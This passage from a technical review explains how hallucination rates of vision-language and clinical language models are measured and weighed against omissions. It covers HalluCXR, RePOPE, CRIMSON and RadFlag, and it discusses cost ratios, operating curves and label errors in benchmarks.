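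The remaining improvement is better evidence that training helped, because early stopping can't account for it. The results also don't mean that the trained models simply stop early. When Lee forced the same three versions to write more, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall, because nearly all the added mentions repeated objects they had already named.

Most of this would not show up in a word count. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original's (93 words versus 90) but named 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2. When Lee matched the models on length instead of recall, early stopping reproduced at most 22% of the improvement for any of the three versions.

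Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, found a similar pattern in six methods that change how a model chooses its words without retraining it. They tested the methods on three older models with 7 billion parameters. Hallucination rates and recall tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.73 on CHAIR. Two methods reduced hallucination while preserving recall, and members of the same group had developed both. The tradeoff is therefore common but not inevitable, at least on models of that generation.

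### Fabrications and omissions in HalluCXR

A study can avoid rewarding silence by counting omissions as errors, as *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, May 2026) does. It tested six models on 856 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public hospital collection. The X-rays were sorted into four strata by number of labeled findings: none (153 X-rays), one (212), two or three (241), and four or more (250). Each model received three prompts per X-ray, one asking for a description of everything visible, one asking a yes or no question about a particular finding, and one asking for a differential diagnosis, which is a list of diseases that could explain the image. This produced 15,408 outputs.

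Wang and Li classified errors into eight types:

| Type | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Reports a finding that is absent | 22,560 |
| Omission | Misses a finding that is present | 13,542 |
| Reasoning error | Draws a wrong clinical inference | 2,921 |
| Severity distortion | Overstates or understates a finding | 1,888 |
| Detail fabrication | Invents specific details | 1,311 |
| Spatial error | Puts a finding in the wrong place | 1,299 |
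| Template overfitting | Gives generic, formulaic text | 1,218 |
| Self-contradiction | Makes conflicting statements | 149 |

Keyword matching can detect only the first two, which make up 80% of the total. Counts for the other six come from the automated judge and exclude GPT-5.1.

The headline hallucination rate, which ranges from 61.9% to 82.3% across models, counts any output in which keyword matching finds a fabrication, an omission or both. The model that always outputs "This is a chest X-ray" would have an error rate of 82.1% on the open descriptions, because 703 of the 856 X-rays show at least one finding for it to miss. Four of the six real models did worse, with rates from 83.2% to 97.2%. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how much the models can detect in an X-ray, since it ranks a model with no information ahead of GPT-5.1 (86.9%).

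The headline rate is also an average over three different tasks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash have nearly the same overall rate, at 71.1% and 71.2%, but they differ on individual tasks. Gemini made errors in 95.7% of its open descriptions, well above GPT-5.1's rate, but it tended to answer "yes", which gave it a lower error rate on the yes-or-no questions. For the differential diagnosis, every model that writes text had an error rate above 96%. Wang and Li acknowledge that some of this is probably due to the prompt, which invites a list of possible diseases.

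Splitting the errors gives a clearer picture of each model:

| Model | Headline rate | Fabrications | Omissions | Fabrications per omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 1,794 | 2,836 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 2,845 | 2,864 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 4,039 | 1,303 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 6,143 | 1,061 | 5.8 |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 4,309 | 2,618 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 3,430 | 2,860 | 1.2 |

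LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini differ by only four percentage points in their overall hallucination rates, but Gemini made more than twice as many fabrications as LLaVA-NeXT and little more than a third as many omissions. BiomedCLIP, which compares the image with the name of each finding instead of writing text, is the only model that clearly omitted more than it fabricated. On normal X-rays, where there is nothing to omit, BiomedCLIP made errors in 7.6% of its outputs and Gemini in 89.1%.

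The counts are approximate. Those for five of the models come from the automated judge, which flagged most of the clean outputs in the validation described earlier. GPT-5.1's counts come from keyword matching, so its row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The balance also differs between findings. Across the dataset, the models most often fabricated lung opacity (a pale area in the lung; 29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%). These are the three most common findings, each present in more than 230 X-rays. The models most often missed a widened central chest (79.8%), fractures (75.0%) and collapsed lungs (71.2%), each present in 30 X-rays or fewer. A model could therefore have a moderate overall rate while missing most fractures.

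Wang and Li attribute this pattern to common findings appearing more often in the training data. That is plausible, since an uncertain model will be right more often if it predicts a common finding. But fractures and small collapsed lungs can also be hard to see, and the study doesn't separate rarity from difficulty. With only 18 fractures in the data, a few wrong labels could shift the omission rate considerably.

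### Trading one error for the other

Wang and Li also combined the six models by voting, counting a finding as reported only if a minimum number of models mentioned it. They changed this minimum but kept the models' outputs the same. In the table, the fabrication rate is the group's false positive rate, and the J values follow from the two error rates.

| Rule | Fabrication | Omission | Precision | F1 | J |
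|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 0.329 | 0.124 | 0.293 | 0.439 | 0.55 |
| At least 2 | 0.149 | 0.300 | 0.423 | 0.527 | 0.55 |
| At least 3 | 0.054 | 0.530 | 0.576 | 0.518 | 0.42 |
| At least 4 | 0.008 | 0.727 | 0.846 | 0.413 | 0.27 |
| At least 5 | 0.000 | 0.808 | 1.000 | 0.322 | 0.19 |
| All 6 | 0.000 | 0.851 | 1.000 | 0.259 | 0.15 |
| Votes weighted by calibration | 0.099 | 0.358 | 0.501 | 0.563 | 0.54 |
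| Votes weighted by finding | 0.050 | 0.519 | 0.599 | 0.534 | 0.43 |

Requiring three models to agree cuts the fabrication rate from 0.329 to 0.054 but raises the omission rate from 0.124 to 0.530. Requiring five gives a fabrication rate that rounds to 0.000 but misses 81% of the findings. Moving down the first six rows is like raising the threshold on a blood test. Each row is a different operating point of the same system, and the best one depends on how much harm each type of error does.

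The 84.8% reduction in fabrication that Wang and Li highlight is the change from the first row to the last. The first row includes everything that any of the six models mentions, so it is bound to contain more fabrications than any single model's output. The percentage therefore overstates the reduction a hospital would see if it replaced one model with the group.

A fairer way to assess the weighted rules is to compare them with simple voting at the same fabrication rate. One weighted rule, which gives more weight to models whose stated confidence better matches their accuracy, had a fabrication rate of 0.099 and an omission rate of 0.358. Simple voting can reach the same fabrication rate by choosing at random, case by case, between the two-vote and three-vote rules, but its omission rate would be about 0.42. That gap of about six percentage points is an improvement in the system, whereas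 the much larger differences between the simple rules only reflect a trade-off between fabrications and omissions.

### F1 and other combined scores

Staying silent doesn't raise a model's F1 score, but the score can still hide which kind of error the model makes. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 models on POPE, and two of the top models had almost identical F1 scores on the benchmark's original labels. The figures below are averages over POPE's three sets of 3,000 questions.

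| Model | F1 | False positives | Misses | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% | 217 | 98 | 93.5% | 85.6% | 0.79 |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0% | 76 | 210 | 86.0% | 94.9% | 0.81 |

InternVL2.5-26B affirmed nearly three times as many absent objects as Ovis2-8B, while Ovis2-8B missed more than twice as many objects that were present. Writing F1 in terms of the table entries shows why the scores tie:

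$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

False positives and false negatives enter only as a sum. A miss costs slightly more than a false positive, because it also removes a true positive. If a model has an F1 of $F$ and misses one more object, its score stays the same as long as it also makes

$$\frac{2-F}{F}$$

fewer false positives. At an F1 of 0.9, this is 1.22. Ovis2-8B had 112 more misses, which about 137 fewer false positives would offset, and it had 141 fewer. At an F1 of 0.5, one miss trades against three false positives. This exchange rate is a by-product of the formula, and it changes with the score itself.

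The voting table contains a similar near tie. The two-vote and three-vote rules have F1 scores of 0.527 and 0.518, but they miss 30% and 53% of findings, respectively. Informative tests with the same Youden's J can also make very different errors. J is 0.55 for both the one-vote and two-vote rules, but their fabrication rates are 33% and 15%.

Some benchmarks therefore measure omissions as well as hallucinations. Guo and colleagues describe AMBER, which reports hallucination scores and the share of labeled objects that a description covers, and ARGUS, which reports separate hallucination and omission rates for video descriptions.

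### Separate rates in clinical notes

The same approach works for text. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) evaluated notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. It covered 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, for a total of 450 notes. The experiments mostly varied the prompt or the steps for producing the note. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of the note, and whether the note left out any clinically relevant sentence of the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

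| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the error | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations per note, but the omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage. This is because the hallucination percentage is a share of the sentences in the note, while the omission percentage is a share of the sentences in the transcript, which has nearly four times as many. Many transcript sentences are presumably greetings and small talk that no note should include, so 3.45% probably understates the share of relevant information that the notes lost.

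A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, as Asgari and colleagues emphasize, but omissions were so much more frequent that there were still more than three major omissions for every major hallucination. A study that reported only the 1.47% hallucination rate would have left out most of the errors that could affect a patient.

Having both rates also helped the researchers judge changes to the prompt. Between Experiments 3 and 8, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. Experiment 5, which had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, was worse on both, with 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. Compared with the original prompt, Experiment 8 produced fewer omissions but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor, so it would have looked worse if judged on hallucinations alone.

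These counts are small. The researchers also refined their prompts on the transcripts they used for testing, so the best prompts might do somewhat worse on new consultations. The 1.47% is an average over all 18 experiments, including the unsuccessful ones, so it doesn't describe any particular system.

A fall in both the hallucination rate and the omission rate is stronger evidence of improvement than a fall in only one, because a model can't lower both by saying less. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that, for stroke treatment, using several AI agents instead of one language model lowered the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%.

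### What a single rate is still good for

A single rate is useful for tracking one model under fixed conditions. Asgari and colleagues compared each new version with a baseline on the same transcripts and tried to change only one thing at a time. A developer can likewise rerun a model after every update on the same images, with the same prompt, length limit and scoring rules. A sudden change in the rate then indicates a change in the model's behavior.

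A rise in the hallucination rate is a reason to investigate, but a fall is harder to interpret, because an update that made the model say less would also lower the rate. Counting the distinct objects or findings that the model names is an easy check, since it doesn't require knowing what the images contain. If the rate falls while this count holds steady, the model is probably making fewer errors and not just fewer claims.

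A combined rate can also estimate workload. If a radiologist has to correct every report that contains either kind of error, a hospital can use the share of such reports for planning, provided its images resemble those in the study.

Comparisons between studies are much less safe. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, lists published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches the rate per sentence from Asgari and colleagues. Their notes have about 29 sentences each, so a rate per note would be higher.

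## How should omissions and fabrications be weighed against each other?

Error rates alone often don't show which of two systems is better, because one may fabricate less while the other omits less. To choose between them, an evaluator also has to check whether the difference comes only from their thresholds and decide how much harm each kind of error does.

### Operating curves

Suppose a system gives every finding on a list a score from 0 to 100 and reports those that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces fabrications but increases omissions, as requiring more votes did in *HalluCXR*. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the system's ROC curve. A system with no information about the image stays on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and better systems have curves closer to the top left corner. Changing the threshold moves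 a system along its curve but does not raise the curve.

Comparing single points can therefore make a change of threshold look like an improvement. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave an automated judge 300 clinical texts, 156 of which contained an error labeled by physicians. They tried two versions of the instructions, one of which also asked whether the text was complete. The added question raised the share of faulty texts flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but also raised the share of sound texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. When thresholds were set so that each version flagged 10% of the sound texts, both caught 51.3% of the faulty ones, which shows that the added question had only made the judge flag more texts of both kinds.

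Another change did raise the curve. On clinical notes with a fact removed, the best of the simple scoring judges flagged 8.3% of the incomplete notes and 6.5% of the complete ones. When a prompt had the judge list the facts from the consultation and check each one against the note, it flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes and 6.2% of the complete ones. The false-alarm rates are nearly equal, so a lower threshold can't explain the gain, though the larger reasoning budget used with the new prompt may have contributed. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) likewise compares detectors by the share of hallucinations each one catches at a 10% false-alarm rate.

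In a model study, the natural way to compare methods is to match their omission rates and then compare their fabrication rates. In *HalluCXR*, calibration-weighted voting fabricates 9.9% of the absent findings, while simple voting would fabricate about 12.5% at the same omission rate. Label-aware voting, which weights each model by its record on the finding in question, improves less on simple voting. At an omission rate of 51.9%, it fabricates 5.0% of the absent findings, compared with about 5.9% for simple voting.

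If one system's curve is higher everywhere, it is better for every user with the same mix of cases. If the curves cross, the choice depends on which part of the curve a user needs. The area under the whole curve, a common summary, can then be larger for the wrong system because it includes thresholds that nobody would use.

### The expected cost per finding

To choose a point on a curve, a user has to put a price on each error. Let $p$ be the prevalence, $o$ the omission rate, $f$ the fabrication rate, and $c_o$ and $c_f$ the costs of one omission and one fabrication. The expected cost per finding checked is

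$$\text{Cost} = p \times o \times c_o + (1-p) \times f \times c_f$$

The unit can be money, time or harm to patients. Only the ratio $r = c_o / c_f$ affects which system comes out cheapest.

In *HalluCXR*, the finding is present in about 13.5% of image-finding pairs, so 1,000 pairs contain about 135 present findings and 865 absent ones. Calibration-weighted voting would miss 0.358 × 135 ≈ 48 of the present findings and fabricate 0.099 × 865 ≈ 86 of the absent ones. The table applies the same calculation to the other rules, with each fabrication given a weight of 1.

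| Rule | Omissions | Fabrications | Cost at r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 5 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report nothing | 135 | 0 | 135 | 270 | 675 | 1,350 |
| At least 1 of 6 | 17 | 285 | 301 | 318 | 368 | 452 |
| At least 2 | 41 | 129 | 169 | 210 | 331 | 534 |
| At least 3 | 72 | 47 | 118 | 190 | 404 | 762 |
| At least 4 | 98 | 7 | 105 | 203 | 498 | 988 |
| Calibration-weighted | 48 | 86 | 134 | 182 | 327 | 569 |
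| Label-aware | 70 | 43 | 113 | 183 | 394 | 744 |

Calibration-weighted voting produces about 42 more fabrications and 22 fewer omissions than label-aware voting. It is therefore the better choice when an omission is more than about 1.95 times as bad as a fabrication. Wang and Li recommend calibration-weighted voting for screening and label-aware voting for confirming a diagnosis, and this ratio gives a threshold for choosing between them.

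The best voting rule depends on how bad an omission is relative to a fabrication. Requiring four votes is best when the two errors are about equally bad, and accepting any single vote is best once an omission is about 6.6 times as bad as a fabrication. Above about 35 times, reporting all 12 findings on every X-ray without consulting the models would be better still. The three-vote rule is never best, because label-aware voting makes fewer errors of both kinds. When the two errors are equally bad, the one-vote and two-vote rules are worse than reporting nothing, and calibration-weighted voting, which had the highest F1 score, is barely better than reporting nothing.

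These ratios depend on prevalence as well as the error rates. If prevalence were 5% and the error rates stayed the same, calibration-weighted voting would overtake label-aware voting at a ratio of 5.8 instead of 1.95, because there would be fewer findings to miss and more chances to fabricate.

Summary scores that don't mention costs still imply a ratio. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, treats the two errors as equally costly. Choosing the rule with the highest Youden's J gives the same result as minimizing expected cost at $r = (1-p)/p$, which is 6.4 in *HalluCXR* and would be 99 at a prevalence of 1%. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, express the same relationship through the slope of the ROC curve. The cheapest operating point is where the slope equals

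$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{c_f}{c_o}$$

and J is highest where the slope is one. Costly omissions call for a point on the flat upper part of the curve, where a user accepts many more fabrications for a small gain in sensitivity.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers often do this calculation in terms of benefit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define the net benefit of a test as

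$$\text{Net benefit} = \text{sensitivity} \times p - (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p) \times w$$

Here $w$ is the odds at the threshold probability, which is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. Suppose a doctor would do up to ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. The threshold probability is then 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Doctors may find it easier to say how many biopsies they would accept than to state a ratio of harms.

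In the notation above, $w$ is $1/r$ and net benefit equals $p - \text{Cost}/c_o$, so net benefit and expected cost always rank systems in the same order. For calibration-weighted voting at a ratio of two, the net benefit is 44 per 1,000 pairs, which is equivalent to detecting 44 of the 135 findings without fabricating any.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability and compares the test with acting on every patient and acting on none. Acting on none has a net benefit of zero but can still cause harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, includes a hypothetical system that recommends nothing. That system risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems tested. Most of the severe errors made by the tested systems were also omissions.

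A threshold that gives a high J can still give a poor net benefit. Rousson and Zumbrunn predicted deaths from heart disease among 4,658 people and picked the cutoff with the highest J, a predicted risk of 31%. For users whose own threshold was much above or below 31%, applying that cutoff was worse than treating everyone or no one.

### Grading severity

The formula gives every omission the same cost, although missing a collapsed lung is much worse than missing a harmless extra rib. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, address this by weighting each finding in a chest X-ray report:

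| Severity | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Tension pneumothorax (trapped air putting pressure on the heart and lungs) | 1 |
| Affects treatment but not urgent | Nodule | 0.5 |
| Minor but worth recording | Extra rib in the neck | 0.25 |
| Expected or harmless | Age-related changes in the spine | 0 |

A finding's weight can vary between patients. Calcium in the aorta is expected at age 75 but may need investigation at 25. If every reported finding is described correctly, the score is the total weight of the correct findings minus the total weight of the fabricated ones, all divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference report. Negative scores are rescaled to stay above −1. A report that lists no abnormalities scores zero unless the patient is healthy.

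Adding up the weights implies that enough small errors equal one grave error. Suppose an X-ray shows a tension pneumothorax and four minor findings, with a total weight of 2. A report that mentions only the pneumothorax scores 0.5, and so does one that mentions only the four minor findings. Baharoon and colleagues want a missed life-threatening abnormality to dominate the evaluation, but here it doesn't. A single wrong detail can matter just as much. *ReEvalMed* (2025) describes an 8 cm tumor reported as 4 cm, an error that could change the treatment entirely. Under the *CRIMSON* formula, a non-urgent finding with one significant error of this kind keeps half its credit.

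Ranking reports by their urgent errors first, and using smaller errors only to break ties, would avoid the problem with the pneumothorax. But one urgent error would then outweigh any number of missed nodules, which is also hard to defend. Counting errors separately at each severity level avoids both problems but doesn't produce a single ranking.

Weighting errors by severity doesn't settle how much a fabrication should count relative to an omission. In *CRIMSON*, fabricating a finding lowers the score as much as missing one of the same severity. But falsely reporting a collapsed lung could lead to an unnecessary chest tube, while missing one could leave it untreated, and these harms may not be equal.

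In *CRIMSON*, GPT-5.2 assigns the grades under guidelines written with heart and lung radiologists. Its grades were compared with those of three radiologists individually, and they matched on 75% to 82% of the errors that both GPT-5.2 and the radiologist had identified. Most disagreements were between neighboring levels, but a difference of one level can halve or double an error's weight.

A written rubric appears to help graders agree on how important a detail is. Fox and colleagues found that two language models grading the same details without a rubric had a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where zero is chance agreement and one is perfect. With a rubric, kappa was 0.66, although that comparison used a different pair of models and a larger set of details. A clinician from outside the study later applied the rubric to 12 findings and gave the same grade for nine and a neighboring grade for three.

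Agreement within one level can be misleading when the scale is short. Wang and Li graded errors from 1 to 3, mostly with an automated judge, and report that its grades were within one level of the human grades 97.1% of the time. A judge that graded every error 2 would have scored 100%. They also count any "missed finding" as level 3, so a high share of severe errors may partly reflect how many omissions a model makes rather than how harmful they are.

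### Filtering and refusal

A system can also lower its error rate by withholding low-confidence answers. Withholding more of them is another way to move the operating point, and it has its own drawbacks.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, filtered answers by how consistent they were. They asked GPT-4o each of 706 questions about medical images 15 times, with a setting that makes its answers vary, and had the model group the answers by meaning. If $P_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the discrete semantic entropy is

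$$-\sum_i P_i \log_{10} P_i$$

Entropy is zero when all 15 answers to a question agree and about 1.18 when all differ. Wienholt and colleagues rejected questions with an entropy above 0.3, and accuracy rose from 51.7% on all 706 questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. This threshold still allows substantial disagreement, since a split of nine answers to six has an entropy of 0.29.

The published percentages give the full table:

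| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | 255 | 79 |
| **Rejected** | 110 | 262 |

The filter removed 77% of the wrong answers and 30% of the correct ones. The 79 wrong answers that passed include confident errors, which no consistency check can catch, because the entropy is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer 15 times.

The rejected questions were also the more useful ones. The filter kept 114 of the 125 questions about the type of scan, but only 11 of the 125 about what was abnormal in the image. GPT-4o answered four of those 11 correctly. In a separate set of 206 cases that asked for a diagnosis, the filter kept 29. If GPT-4o had kept its original accuracy on each type of question, the new mix alone would have raised its overall accuracy to about 69%, so about 18 of the 25 percentage points gained came from dropping the harder types of question. GPT-4o is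 an old model, but any filter can be checked the same way, by comparing accuracy before and after filtering within each type of question.

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) works on individual claims, so it can withhold one sentence without discarding the whole report. The report-writing model MedVersa produced one main report per X-ray and ten more varied ones. GPT-4 then counted how many of the ten supported each sentence of the main report, and the method flagged sentences with too little support. The researchers set the threshold on separate reports, trying limits of 2% and 5% on the share of true sentences flagged.

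| Limit | Hallucinated sentences flagged (of 522) | True sentences flagged (of 906) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84 | 19 | 82% |
| 5% | 147 | 54 | 73% |

The 5% limit catches 28% of the hallucinated sentences. Whether to choose it over the 2% limit depends on the extra sentences it flags, not on its average precision. Moving from 2% to 5% flags 63 more hallucinated sentences and 35 more true ones, a ratio of 1.8 to 1, compared with 4.4 to 1 for the sentences already flagged. If flagged sentences are deleted, the 5% limit is better only when losing a true sentence is less than 1.8 times as harmful as leaving in a hallucinated one. These counts rely on GPT-4's labels, which matched clinicians' labels for 84% of 547 sentences.

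Zhang and colleagues also tried flagging whole reports with two or more suspect sentences. The 57 flagged MedVersa reports averaged 4.2 hallucinations, compared with 1.9 in the other 151. With another model, RaDialog, the flagged reports covered more of the radiologists' content than the accepted ones, so rejecting them would have discarded some of the more complete reports.

Deleting unsupported findings can increase omissions of some conditions even when average scores improve. In *CheXPoT*, Guo, Ansari and Youssef (2026) used a separate image classifier to check reports by MedGemma-4B on 4,145 X-rays and remove unsupported findings. Average precision rose from 19.2% to 46.8% and average recall from 28.5% to 52.4%, but these averages include "No Finding" as a label, which accounts for more than half of all positive labels. Recall for "No Finding" rose from 14.5% to 67.2%, while recall for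 a collapsed lung fell from 31.7% to 14.9%.

The published rates imply that the corrections removed about 316 false reports of a collapsed lung and 17 true ones. For this finding, the corrections were worthwhile only if missing a collapsed lung is less than about 19 times as bad as fabricating one. For pleural effusion, the break-even ratio is about eight. The classifier's thresholds were set to maximize F1 for each finding, so nobody chose these ratios directly.

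The harm from a refusal also depends on what happens next. If a radiologist answers the rejected question or checks the flagged sentence, the refusal adds a few minutes of work. If nobody does, it has the same effect as an omission. A three-by-two table has a separate row for refusals, so users can give them whichever weight fits their setting.

### Fixed weights or a published curve

Benchmark designers can either set the weights and publish one score, or publish the operating points and let users apply their own weights. Fixed weights give everyone the same ranking and prevent developers from seeing the results and then choosing whichever ratio favors their model. They also spare users from estimating harms they may never have quantified.

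The case against fixed weights is that reasonable users disagree about how bad one error is relative to the other. Rousson and Zumbrunn describe this ratio as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) considers threshold probabilities from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert, which corresponds to treating a missed cancer as 19 to 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Over the same range of ratios in *HalluCXR*, the best choice changes from calibration-weighted voting to accepting any single vote.

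The relative frequency of the two errors also varies between tasks. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) pooled results from 30 models, which left out 33.4% of the required decisions and got 0.3% wrong during the initial work-up. During staging, when doctors determine how far a cancer has spread, the models left out 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong. With a fixed weight on omissions, the overall score would depend mostly on work-up if the weight were heavy and mostly on staging if it were light.

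Some developers therefore let the weights vary. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the company Harrison.ai proposes a score with adjustable weights, so that an emergency department can emphasize catching urgent findings and a cancer clinic can emphasize precise description. Another option is to average net benefit over a stated range of thresholds, as *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026) does for 5% to 50%. This average is not fully neutral, because more than half of that range corresponds to ratios below three to one.

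Publishing the curve has practical limits, since many models that write text provide only one operating point. Even with a curve, users still need a ratio to choose. Vickers and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that nobody could use a model's predictions to make a decision without a threshold probability.

On balance, the case for publishing the numbers of omissions and fabrications at each severity level is stronger than the case for publishing only a weighted score. Readers can calculate a weighted score from these counts but can't recover the counts from the score. A benchmark that publishes the counts can still rank models by a default weighting of the two errors, provided that its developers set the weighting before seeing the results.

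## How do errors in image labels distort the measured rate?

Most benchmark designers reuse image labels that other people made for another purpose, such as training object detectors, and those labels contain mistakes. If the annotators of a street photograph overlooked a bicycle behind a van, the benchmark treats the bicycle as absent and counts a model's correct mention of it as a fabrication.

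Benchmarks that borrow labels from another dataset can also have a higher rate of label errors than the original. ImageNet is a photograph collection that researchers have long used to test image classifiers. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that benchmarks derived from ImageNet have 1.7 to 5.8 times its rate of label errors. One plausible reason is that designers who select difficult images also select mislabeled ones.

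### The two directions of error

Suppose a benchmark asks whether an object is in an image. Let $f$ be the model's true false positive rate and $s$ its sensitivity. Let $r$, which stood for a cost ratio in the last section, now be the share of images labeled "no" that do contain the object. On those images the model says "yes" with probability $s$, and the benchmark records each of these correct answers as a fabrication. On the other images labeled "no", it fabricates with probability $f$. The apparent false positive rate is therefore

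$$(1-r)f + rs$$

With $f$ = 2%, $s$ = 95% and $r$ = 1.7%, this comes to about 3.6%. Fewer than one "no" label in fifty is wrong, yet nearly half of the recorded fabrications are correct answers. Even a perfect model would appear to fabricate 1.7% of the time, so a benchmark can't reliably measure fabrication rates close to its own error rate.

Now let $q$ be the share of images labeled "yes" that don't contain the object. The apparent sensitivity is

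$$(1-q)s + qf$$

If $q$ is 9.3%, the same model appears to have a sensitivity of 86% instead of 95%. When a "yes" label is wrong, the benchmark counts a correct "no" as an omission and a fabricated object as a correct detection. The term $qf$ is the share of "yes" questions on which the benchmark misses a fabrication in this way.

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the apparent Youden's J:

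$$J_{\text{apparent}} = (1-q-r)\,J$$

In the example, J falls from 0.93 to 0.83. The formulas assume that the model is no more likely to err on a mislabeled image than on any other. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive equivalent results for medical tests. Under this assumption, an imperfect reference standard can make an informative test look worse than it is but never better. The imperfect standard also reduces every model's J by the same factor, so ranking the models by J would give the same order.

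The value of $r$ depends on how common the object is as well as on how careful the annotators were. If annotators miss one object in ten and never label an absent one, $r$ is 0.1% for an object that appears in 1% of images and 2.4% for one that appears in 20%. Benchmarks that ask about likely objects will therefore have a larger share of their "no" labels wrong.

### What relabeling POPE found

Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel POPE's 500 MSCOCO images and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. POPE's three sets share the same "yes" questions but have different "no" questions.

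| Original label | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random set | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular set | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial set | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all sets | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve a similar or related object. For example, annotators labeled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The wrong "no" labels mostly involve objects that are hard to see, such as people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. Wrong "no" labels are rarest in the random set, as its low prevalence would suggest, because an object picked at random is unlikely to be in the photograph.

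*PVFH-Bench* (2026), a newer hallucination benchmark, has the same imbalance at lower rates. In a manual check of a sample, 4.7% of the "present" labels and 0.9% of the "absent" labels were wrong.

Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. On the random set, false positives nearly doubled for most models. Ovis2-8B's count, for example, rose from 22 to 45. The counts changed little on the popular set and fell slightly on the adversarial set, from 132 to 114 for Ovis2-8B.

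The random set has almost no wrong "no" labels, so correcting them can't account for the doubling. The extra false positives come from the wrong "yes" labels, which had caused fabrications to be counted as correct answers.

### When models and annotators make the same mistake

The formula above predicts far too few hidden fabrications for InternVL2.5-8B. Relabeling confirmed 1,476 of the absences in the random set, and the model fabricated an object in at most 3.3% of them. At that rate, it would have answered "yes" to about five of the 139 questions with a wrong "yes" label, but it answered "yes" to at least 53.

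| Model | False positives, original labels | False positives, corrected labels | "Yes" to wrongly labeled objects | "Yes" to confirmed absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 48 | 101 | at least 38% | at most 3.3% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 60 | 111 | at least 37% | at most 4.1% |
| Ovis2-8B | 22 | 45 | at least 17% | at most 1.5% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 10 | 29 | at least 14% | at most 0.7% |

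The limits in the last two columns follow from the published counts. Even if all 48 of InternVL2.5-8B's original false positives remained after the correction, the other 53 false positives in the corrected count would have to come from the wrongly labeled questions.

This is probably because a scooter that looks like a motorcycle to an annotator also looks like one to a model. Models trained on MSCOCO may also have learned its annotators' habits. Either way, the model's errors are correlated with the annotators' errors, so the simple formulas no longer hold. In the more general formulas of Subtil and colleagues, a test that tends to err on the same cases as the reference standard gains apparent sensitivity and specificity, and this gain can outweigh the loss from the label errors themselves. InternVL2.5-8B's false positive rate was 3.2% with the original labels and 6.3% with the corrected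 ones, so the label errors had roughly halved the measured rate.

Annotators' omissions can also be correlated with the model's. The objects that annotators overlook tend to be small or partly hidden, and a model is likely to overlook many of them as well. If the model in the first example detected 30% of the objects that annotators overlooked instead of 95%, its apparent false positive rate would be 2.5%, not 3.6%.

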